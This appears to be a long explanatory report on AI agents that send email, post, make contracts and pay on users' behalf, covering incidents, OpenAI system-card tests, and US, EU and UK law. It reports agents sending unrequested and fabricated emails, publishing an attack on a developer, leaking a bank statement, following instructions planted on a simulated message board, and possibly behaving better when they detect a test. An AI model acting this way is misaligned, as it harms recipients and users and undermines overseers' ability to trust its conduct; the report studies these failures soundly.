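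The agent confirmed that the email had gone out, and even checked that the number of messages in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. But such checks can't show whether the recipient wants the message.

No person reviewed the emails. The organisers had given the agents broad permission by setting an open-ended goal and supplying working accounts, and they had seen similar behaviour before. Over two weeks that autumn, four Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or fabrications, but many reached no one because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Summaries on AI Digest, the project's website, describe emails to more than 50 charities, which brought no replies, and more than 120 marketing emails for a puzzle game. An AI wrote those summaries, so the numbers may be unreliable.

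Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time. That is fair for a single thank-you note, but Willison objected that only people should decide to take up a stranger's time, however good the email is.

After the complaints, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Willison first thought disabling the accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere. A reliable block would therefore have to cover webmail sites as well as the email tool.

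### A bank statement in the company chat

In the third case, an agent working for an entrepreneur named Shane Mack confused the names of two chats and posted his bank statement, with all his spending, to a company-wide Slack channel. InternetUA, which reported this second-hand, doesn't say whether Mack had approved the message or had asked the agent to send the statement to anyone.

If the account is accurate, asking Mack to confirm might not have prevented the mistake, because he would have seen a document he recognised and a channel name much like the right one. A warning that 200 people could read the channel would have been more useful than its name.

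The three cases went wrong in different ways. The Village agent sent a polite message to someone who didn't want it, MJ Rathbun published something nobody should have published, and Mack's agent apparently sent an ordinary document to the wrong people.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes several tests of outside communication. In one set, models did tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales applications. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

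OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions that tell the model when to get the user's approval. The policy covers only "certain communications", so a model that follows it can still send some messages without asking. The table gives the rates of unauthorised external communication.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
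| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut the older models' rates by about 35% to 53%. Astra did better without the policy than any older model did with it, which suggests that training mattered more than the written instructions. Since OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, the rates don't show how often an agent sends an unwanted email in ordinary use.

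Agents can also write to other agents. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had posted on a public German wiki, according to Nolan (2026). For the system card, OpenAI tested whether a model would join such a conversation when its user hadn't asked it to. The model had a browsing task but no internet connection. It could reach only a simulated message board, stored in the browser's cache, where other agents appeared to have left instructions encouraging it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access.

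In almost every run, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol found the board, as OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate in 84% of samples and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Astra communicated in 27% and followed none of them. GPT-6 Sol, a later model in Astra's family, communicated about as often as Astra, in 26% of samples, but carried out the unauthorised action in 11%, so how often a model communicates with strangers is a poor guide to whether it will follow their instructions.

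OpenAI repeated the test with dots, which also run on Astra. The dots didn't engage with the board in any run, down from 27%, probably because their confirmation policy restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it.

Astra's result of zero on the message-board test is encouraging, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. But the test covers only one artificial board. In a separate simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would when writing to real people.

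Dots also have a second model that reviews certain actions and can block them. To test it, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots to create 30 cases in which the agent sent or published something beyond the user's instructions, along with similar sets for other kinds of harm. OpenAI reports that the reviewer did well overall but somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. Instructions like "respond how you want" can leave this unclear.

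### What recipients are owed

A recipient should at least be able to find out that an AI wrote the message. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's amendments to the Act postponed several other duties but did not delay this one.

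An agent that handles email correspondence on its own seems to fall under the rule. The rule presumably doesn't apply when a user asks an AI for a draft, reads it and sends it personally, because the recipient is then corresponding with a person. Article 50 separately requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so it may not cover a hobbyist's blogging agent.

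California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people in California about whether they are dealing with a bot, when the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law concerns bots on public websites and applications, and probably doesn't cover private email. Neither the thank-you note to Pike nor the attack on Shambaugh was meant to sell anything or influence a vote.

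Disclosure did not prevent either incident. The email to Pike carried a notice that it came from an AI system, and MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent. Disclosure did help Shambaugh, who told Weiss that he was never afraid because he knew there was no angry, unhinged person behind the post. It did not help Pike, who objected to receiving the email at all. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* points out that in the 1980s Pike himself designed a program that posted to an online discussion group under a human-sounding name, and that many readers took it for a person.

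A notice should also identify who is responsible. The Village emails were signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from an agent that said it was AI and had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent as saying that it was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity. That rule stops the agent from posing as the operator, but the recipient has nobody to complain to unless the agent also says whom it works for.

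OpenAI's usage policies prohibit spam and impersonation, and Anthropic's prohibit using its products to convince people they are talking to a human when they aren't. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These rules are hard to enforce against an operator who doesn't want to be found. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh thought that tracing the operator would take a series of subpoenas, starting with GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code.

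### Bulk email and automated calls

US law protects recipients more strongly against telephone calls than against email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 doesn't require a business to get permission before it sends a commercial email. The sender must use honest headers and subject lines, identify the message as an advertisement, include a postal address and let the recipient opt out. The sender must honour an opt-out request within ten business days. The Act covers single commercial emails as well as mass mailings, whether a person or an agent wrote them. It doesn't apply these rules to a thank-you note that sells nothing.

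An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last could write again to someone who has asked it to stop. The harness should therefore keep a list of people who have opted out and check every address against it.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to get consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a mobile or home telephone. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

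The consent rule doesn't generally cover ordinary business landlines, so it generally allows calls like the ones Google's assistant makes to shops. It's less clear whether the rule allows such calls to a sole trader who uses a mobile for work, though anyone who advertises a number has arguably agreed to calls from customers.

### The case for letting agents write freely

Most correspondence is routine. If a colleague asks whether Thursday at three is convenient and the calendar is empty, a user gains little from approving a "yes". Reading and approving a two-line reply can take nearly as long as writing it, and a mistake about the time can usually be fixed with one more email. People have long let secretaries answer routine letters without reading each one.

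Some recipients don't mind hearing from an agent. *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes a sales email that Danjou received from an agent called Elif, which was open about being an AI. Danjou found the conversation more useful than most of the unsolicited sales emails he gets from people. He also recognised that Elif might have emailed 500 people that day, and that its honesty might be a sales technique.

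SaaStr, which sells event sponsorships, says its AI agents sent nearly 60,000 emails in six months. Its human sales staff had each sent 75 to 300 personalised emails a month, so the agents sent as many as roughly 33 to 133 people would have. Among potential sponsors who had contacted the company and never heard back, 70% opened the agent's email. SaaStr is promoting its own methods, and people may open emails they don't welcome. But these people had written first, and a late answer from an agent was probably better than none.

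The argument is strong for replies and weaker for messages to strangers. The effort of writing a personal email used to limit how many a person could send, and agents remove that limit. If each of SaaStr's 60,000 emails took its recipient ten seconds, together they took about 167 hours of other people's time. The sender has little reason to consider that time, and recipients lose it even if the user approved the emails.

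### Drafts, known recipients and delays

Several arrangements fall between approving every message and approving none. The simplest is for the agent to write drafts and the user to send them. The agent still does most of the work, and the user has a chance to read each message before it goes out.

Another is to let the agent write freely only to people the user already corresponds with. A harness can enforce this easily, because software can compare an address with a list without understanding the email. But some information shouldn't go to every known contact. Mack's colleagues were presumably known contacts, and they still shouldn't have received his bank statement. The harness could also allow financial documents to go only to an accountant, for example, but it would then have to recognise them.

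The agent can also queue a message for ten minutes or an hour and notify the user, who can cancel it. Unlike the usual default, the message goes out if the user does nothing, which is convenient for routine replies but risky if the user is asleep. A queue also shows the user how many messages are waiting, which separate approvals don't. One thank-you note looks harmless, but a user who saw 50 of them waiting to go to strangers would realize that the agent had started a campaign.

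| Case | Would a draft have helped? | Would a known-recipients rule have helped? | Would a delay have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Yes, if the operator had agreed to read it | No, since a public post has no list of recipients | Doubtful, since the agent ran for six more days after the attack |
| Email to Pike | Probably, if the organisers had reviewed it | Yes, since Pike was a stranger | Only if someone had watched the queue |
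| Bank statement on Slack | Only if Mack had noticed the wrong channel | Probably not, since it went to colleagues | Perhaps, if the notice had shown who could read it |

A sensible default might combine them. Replies to known contacts could go out after a short delay if they contain no new attachment or promise. Public posts, first messages to strangers and anything with a sensitive file would wait as drafts. The harness can easily check recipients and attachments, but a person or another model would still need to check for promises.

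A business that regularly writes to strangers would find this default too strict. It could approve a list of recipients and the general content once, then set a daily cap on new contacts. The cap would limit messages roughly as a budget limits purchases, though someone would still have to decide how many strangers an agent may reasonably contact in a day.

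## Is a person bound by what their software agent agrees to?

A promise that an agent sends by email may bind the user even if the user never read it, and in the United States it usually will. An agent should therefore be slow to send one. American law treats the agent as the user's tool, so what the agent agrees to counts as the user's own agreement. Similarly, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said. Of the exceptions, legislators wrote the most useful one for people who make a mistake on a shop's website, and it is hard to apply when the buyer's software makes the mistake.

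### A tool that can make contracts

Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than software companies do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. The Institute's commentary excludes computer programs, which it treats as instruments of whoever uses them. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, the user is in the same legal position as the owner of any other faulty instrument.

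A user can sue a human assistant who ignores instructions, but an AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so the user has to bring a claim against a company or a person instead.

In the 1990s it was unclear whether a computer could agree to anything without a person involved at the time. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, addressed this question. Every US state except New York has enacted a version.

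UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person's review. This covers both an AI shopping assistant and the checkout on a shop's website. In the Commissioners' example, a customer orders books online and the bookseller's machine confirms the order. This is an "automated transaction" even though a human placed the order, because nobody at the bookseller reviewed it. Most online purchases are therefore automated transactions, including those that a user approves personally.

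Two sections turn the machine's actions into a contract:

- Section 9 covers attribution. An electronic record, such as an order, belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner, for example by showing that the order came through a secure login. The official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's acts.
- Section 14 covers formation. Two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters' explanation is that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

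So if a user's agent and a hotel's booking system settle on a room overnight, there is a contract before anyone wakes up.

Congress passed a matching rule in 2000 in the federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York. A contract can't be denied effect solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law decides when an action is attributable, and the Commissioners were just as cautious on that question. Neither statute has a test for an agent that a malicious web page has hijacked. A thief who guesses a password doesn't normally bind the account's owner, but a hijacked agent is still the user's software, running with the user's permission.

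### A slip at the checkout

Section 10 of UETA gives individuals a way out of some mistakes. Suppose a shopper wants one desk lamp for $40, types "10" in the quantity box and presses the order button. The shopper can cancel the effect of the order if all of these are true:

1. The shopper made the error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", as the rule reads in the Illinois General Assembly's *Effect of change or error*. Here that is the shop's checkout.
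2. The checkout gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, a condition that appears in CounselStack's *New Jersey Statutes*.
3. On learning of the error, the shopper promptly tells the shop about it and explains that they didn't mean to be bound.
4. The shopper takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the shop prefers.
5. The shopper hasn't used the goods or had any benefit from them.

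The last condition is easy to meet for lamps still in their boxes but difficult for a market report that the buyer has already opened. Under the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, the parties may not vary the rule by agreement, so a shop can't avoid it by writing "all sales are final" into its terms.

The second condition gives the shop a reason to add a review screen. If the checkout shows "10 lamps, $400" and asks the shopper to confirm, the shopper has had a chance to correct the number and can no longer undo the order under this rule. Any dispute then falls under the ordinary law of mistake, which is much less favorable to the shopper. Without the screen, the shop has to take back lamps from every customer who mistypes. The drafters intended this incentive, and their comment gives a confirmation screen as an example of how a business can protect itself.

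The review screen at a checkout is a confirmation step on the seller's side. AI developers put their confirmation steps on the buyer's side, which section 10 doesn't clearly cover.

### Does section 10 cover a mistake by the buyer's AI?

Now suppose the shopper asks an AI agent for one lamp and the agent orders ten. The wording works against the shopper, because the error must be "made by the individual", and the shopper asked for the right number.

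The official comment makes the shopper's position worse. It distinguishes a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100, which is an error, from a buyer whose computer system turns an order for 100 into an order for 1,000, which is a change. An agent that turns one lamp into ten looks more like a change, and the escape for individuals mentions only errors. Another part of section 10 covers changes, but only if the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting them, which a shopper and a lamp shop rarely do.

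The shopper can answer that the law should treat the agent consistently. If the agent is only a tool, and its click counts as the shopper's click when the shop wants a contract, then its mistake should count as the shopper's mistake too. Section 10 would presumably protect a typist with a sticky zero key. This is a good argument, but it shifts the loss caused by bad software from the person who chose it to a shop that couldn't inspect it. Section 10 also seems to exist because a person who misspeaks to a human clerk can say "sorry, I meant one", while a person facing a machine often can't. A buyer who uses a machine of their own has less need of that protection. I expect most courts would side with the shop, though the text could also support the shopper's reading.

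Even a shopper who won that point would have trouble with the second condition, which depends on what the shop's system provided. A shop that displayed "10 lamps, $400" to the agent can say it provided a chance to correct the order, and it may not have known that software was reading the page. A review screen that protects a human buyer can therefore protect only the seller when an agent is buying, unless the agent or its harness passes the details to the user.

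ChatGPT Wallet does pass them on. But a user who carelessly approves an order for ten lamps there has made the error in OpenAI's software, while the order they want to get out of is with the shop. Calling the AI the "electronic agent of another person" doesn't help much, because section 10 assumes that the buyer gives notice and returns the goods to the person whose machine they dealt with, which here would be OpenAI rather than the shop.

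### What the user authorised

If a court treated the AI like a human assistant, it would instead ask how much authority the user gave. An assistant told to buy one lamp has actual authority to buy one. If the assistant orders ten, the user may still have to pay for them under apparent authority, the same doctrine that could hold a shop to a discount its chatbot offered. Handing over the login to a customer account might well create apparent authority to buy ten lamps, but it wouldn't for 4,000.

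The doctrine is awkward to apply when the agent doesn't identify itself. The shop then thinks the customer is ordering in person, so it has no belief about anyone's authority to act for them.

Courts have disagreed about whether a sender is bound by a garbled telegram. In the English case *Henkel v Pape* (1870), a buyer who had asked about 50 rifles telegraphed an order for three. The clerk transmitted "the" instead of "three", and the sellers sent all 50. The court made the buyer pay for only three, because the clerk had authority only to send the message as written. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), from Maine, a seller offered wooden laths at "two ten" per thousand, meaning $2.10, and the telegraph company dropped the "ten". The court held the seller to $2.00 because the seller had chosen to use the telegraph. The seller could recover the difference from the telegraph company.

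UETA's view of software as a tool is much closer to *Ayer*. The second half of that decision separates whether the shop gets paid from who ultimately bears the loss.

Many disputes will concern things the user never mentioned. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Goodwin thinks the outcome of a dispute between the user and the platform would depend on the facts, including what the user said and what records exist. A human travel agent would have noticed the problem, but a saved instruction that reads "cheapest fare, one stop" doesn't help the user prove that the problem was obvious.

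### When the other side should have known

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addresses surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. By default, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

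An agent that offers $40,000 for a $40 lamp meets both conditions. An agent that picks an ugly lamp meets neither, because anyone who lets software choose a lamp should expect it to choose badly sometimes. Because of the second condition, sellers don't have to guess how well their customers' software works.

US courts have reached roughly similar results through the law of mistake. A buyer who alone made a mistake can sometimes get out of a contract, mainly if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. All of these rules depend partly on what the other side knew, so they are hard to apply when the other side was also a machine.

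*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, is the leading case on that problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for when market data was too thin. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system, the data became too thin, and B2C2's software sold ether at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

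Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had traded by mistake and B2C2 must have known it. The software itself had no knowledge, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price as a precaution and hadn't foreseen that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

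The majority's test works fairly well for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because somebody chose the rule that produced the price. But nobody at OpenAI decided how many lamps a customer's AI agent should buy. The user who gave the agent its instruction probably has the most relevant knowledge, but doesn't learn about the order until later. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply, though it would also let people undo more trades.

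### Consumer rights in the European Union

EU law relies less on anyone's state of mind. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online seller must give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before ordering. This resembles section 10, but it places a duty on the seller that applies whether or not a particular customer makes a mistake.

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 also requires sellers to show the main details and the total price directly before the consumer orders, and to label the button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the label is less clear than that, the consumer isn't bound. Consumers can also withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, sellers have had to provide an online function for withdrawing, which an agent could presumably use as easily as a person.

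The button rule depends on a human reading the button. When an agent presses it, the words may have no effect on the user, even though the seller has fully complied with the directive. The right to withdraw is more useful because it applies whether the user or the agent pressed the button. But it doesn't cover hotel rooms for specific dates, flights or made-to-order goods, so it would do little for the user who sent an agent to book the London trip.

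### Ten lamps instead of one

The table shows how these rules apply to an agent that was told to buy one $40 lamp through the user's account with a shop but ordered ten.

| Rule | Does the order for ten stand? | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UETA sections 9 and 14 | Yes | Evidence that the order wasn't the user's act, such as a stolen login |
| UETA section 10 | Probably | A court that treats the agent's slip as the user's, and a checkout with no chance to correct it |
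| Apparent authority | Probably | A quantity that should have made the shop doubt the order |
| US law of mistake | Usually | A shop that had reason to know |
| UNCITRAL model law, where enacted | Usually | An order the user couldn't have expected, from a shop that should have realised |
| *Quoine* | Yes | A programmer who set out to profit from such errors |
| EU right of withdrawal | Yes, until the consumer withdraws | Goods that the directive exempts |

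An order for ten lamps is odd for a household but normal for a small hotel, so it is hard to say whether the shop should have suspected a mistake. It would have better reason to suspect one if the customer had ordered ten pianos. It might also have better reason if its own software compares each order with the customer's history, since a shop that uses such data to advertise lamps can't easily claim it didn't know what the customer normally buys.

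A shop could also cause the mistake. If its programmer set the default quantity to ten after noticing that AI agents tend not to change it, that knowledge would count against the shop even under *Quoine*.

The user's behaviour after delivery matters under several of the rules. Someone who keeps all ten lamps and sells nine of them has probably accepted the contract, whatever the agent was told. Delay is also risky, because Section 10 requires prompt notice once the individual learns of the error. An agent that manages the user's inbox might file the order confirmation before the user sees it. The law usually treats what a human assistant knows as known to the employer. It is unclear whether a court would do the same for software that read the email, so it is safer for users not to let an agent archive receipts for its own purchases.

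### Accepting terms to open an account

People usually sign up for a service by ticking a box or pressing a button next to a link to the terms. US courts ask whether the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and whether the customer did something that clearly showed agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey print near a large green button.

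That test depends on what a person would see on the page. An agent that reads the page's underlying code can read grey print as easily as any other text, while its user sees neither the print nor the button. Section 14 of UETA suggests that the contract is still binding, because it doesn't require any individual to have reviewed the terms. Christian Posta, whose agent signed him up for AWS services he didn't want, would therefore have had trouble arguing that he had no contract with Amazon just because he hadn't clicked anything himself.

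Even without an agent, very few people read terms before they accept them, and courts enforce the terms anyway, except for clauses that are unconscionable or, in the EU, unfair to consumers. An agent might help by reading 20 pages of terms in a few seconds and warning the user, for example, that a subscription renews at $90. Goodwin suggests that payment platforms do something like this. It also acknowledges that requiring users to review every seller's terms would reduce their risk but make the product less attractive.

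Sign-up forms often require statements of fact as well as agreement. An agent that ticks "I am over 18" or "I am not a robot" makes a statement in the user's name, and the second one is false. A prudent agent would leave both boxes to the user.

Some websites' terms forbid AI agents altogether, yet an agent may be the one accepting them. If the agent's click binds the user, the user is in breach as soon as the account opens. Otherwise, the site has no contract with the user and loses its arbitration clause and limits on liability. Most site operators would presumably argue that the click is binding.

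### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity tested whether a site can use anti-hacking law to keep agents out. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents, which Amazon's Conditions of Use require and which would make them much easier to block.

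Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

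On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The federal Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which the panel read as meaning a person. It concluded that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because the user entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help, Perplexity probably hadn't accessed them, even if it received screenshots and sent the assistant instructions.

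SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes two further reasons for the panel's caution. The Act is also a criminal statute, so Amazon's reading could have made criminals of ordinary shoppers who used Comet. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It had complained that the assistant made shopping on its site worse, but the judges thought customers who chose to use an assistant would blame the assistant.

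Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That is the latest ruling in the case. The panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on "access", on the evidence so far, and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. The panel also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

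Amazon has taken up that suggestion. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent breaches conditions the users had agreed to.

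Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's point about identification seems strong to me, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't offer it a suitable checkout or query a strange order. Amazon also has an interest in keeping shoppers on pages full of its own recommendations, which is a less attractive reason for a ban.

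The ruling that helped Perplexity could be bad for its users. If the user is the one who enters Amazon's site, the user is also the one who breaks Amazon's rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Such lawsuits would be expensive and unpopular, and Amazon would struggle to prove a loss from a shopper who paid full price. Closing the shopper's account would be much simpler, and someone with ten years of orders and a library of e-books might mind that more than a lawsuit.

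Goldman sees a problem whether or not the law lets sites ban agents by contract. If it does, people may have to check whether they have permission before they visit each site. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and it isn't obvious why the law should ignore them.

### Where scholars and reformers disagree

When the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, it assumed that electronic agents would follow preset programming. It foresaw that some might come to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the Act's definition of an electronic agent. Scholars disagree about how much adaptation is necessary.

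In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for applying the law of agency to software. A user would then be bound by what the agent had real or apparent authority to do, and a shop that ought to have doubted an order would bear the loss. In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Scholz similarly proposed treating some algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them. She worried about companies that benefit from an opaque program's decisions and then deny having intended them.

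Under the Restatement's simpler view, a shop always knows whom to bill. But that view treats an error caused by a sticky keyboard the same as an agent ignoring a clear instruction. Under agency law, the outcome would depend on what the user told the agent, but a shop can't see that conversation. I doubt the extra accuracy would justify the disputes for small purchases, but it might for a $50,000 contract, where the shop has time to telephone the buyer.

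Reform bodies have mostly continued to treat the user as responsible, while looking for protections to add. The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and academics, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The rules generally attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer, but they impose duties on the company that supplies it, including duties about the consumer's control over the assistant and conflicts of interest. The duties about conflicts of interest would matter for an agent like Muse, whose maker plans to take a share of each sale. In a 2023 report, the Institute also proposed that traders generally shouldn't bar consumers from using such assistants, which is close to the opposite of Amazon's position.

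In Britain, the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025) raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality but didn't recommend it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a draft statement on liability for AI for consultation in January 2026. It starts from the more conventional position that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be liable for anything. Legal personality would do little to help a shop with nine returned lamps, or the user who had to post them, unless the law also required the AI to have money or insurance.

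## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and how is authority proved?

A user whose agent orders ten lamps instead of one may have a binding contract with the shop and still get the money back from the bank, because payment law has its own rules about who bears a loss. The outcome usually depends mainly on whether the account holder authorised the payment. This is easy to determine when a thief uses a stolen card, but much harder when the user deliberately gave an agent access and it bought the wrong thing.

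### Debit cards and bank payments in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. They limit what a consumer can lose to unauthorised payments. Someone who reports a lost card within two business days loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and a consumer who doesn't report a charge within 60 days of the bank statement can lose more.

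Under the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a payment is unauthorised only if all of these are true:

1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

There is also an exception for anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. That person's payments count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies this to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If you lend your nephew a debit card for $20 of petrol and he buys a $400 phone, you are "fully liable".

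An AI agent that overspends seems to leave its user in the same position. If the law treats the agent as a person, the user furnished the access device and the exception applies. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the user made the payment and the first condition isn't met. Logging in to a shop with a saved card, as Geoffrey Fowler did for Operator, probably counts as furnishing access to a bank account, because "other means of access" is a broad term.

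Lawyers and banks disagree about how settled the question of who pays is. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible to the bank for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says only that the limits on consumers' losses "may not apply" to agents. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), which draws on an interview with the association's head of policy, says no one has a clear answer yet. For ordinary overspending, the wording of the rule supports Goodwin's view.

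The law is less clear when a malicious web page takes control of the agent. Under the commentary, a payment is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. That should cover a criminal who tricks an agent into revealing a card number and then uses the number. The rule is harder to apply if the page causes the agent to buy a worthless product, because the criminal never had the card.

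Regulation E also lets consumers dispute "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, warns that banks could end up covering agents' mistakes without meaning to. But a bank that sent the payment exactly as instructed can reasonably argue that the transfer was correct, even if the agent misread the user's request.

A user who stops trusting an agent should therefore disconnect it and also tell the bank, because the exception lasts until the bank is told. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. Purchases then fall under the less generous debit rules, but the user can't lose much more than the balance if overdrafts are off.

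Businesses have less protection. State law on wire transfers and commercial payments lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. According to Goodwin, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if the payment was unauthorised. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers should set the agent's limits before the payment order reaches the bank.

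### Credit cards

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. If someone without authority uses only the card number online, the cardholder owes nothing, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. But the definition of unauthorised use is narrower than the one for debit cards. It excludes use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority, and state law decides whether they have that authority.

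Courts have held cardholders responsible for charges made by people they trusted. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its card for a leased jet, but not for charter flights. The pilot charged $89,025.97 for charter flights anyway, and the court held that this use was not "unauthorized". In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a firm had created apparent authority by repeatedly paying an accounting manager's charges after receiving notice of them.

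If an agent makes unwanted purchases for six months and the user pays every card bill without reading it, the issuer can cite the second case to argue that the user accepted the arrangement.

The issuer's investigation may not help either. The commentary suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's past spending, checking where the shop sent the goods, and looking at where the cardholder normally shops. If an agent buys the wrong monitor from the user's usual shop and has it sent to the user's home, the purchase passes all three checks.

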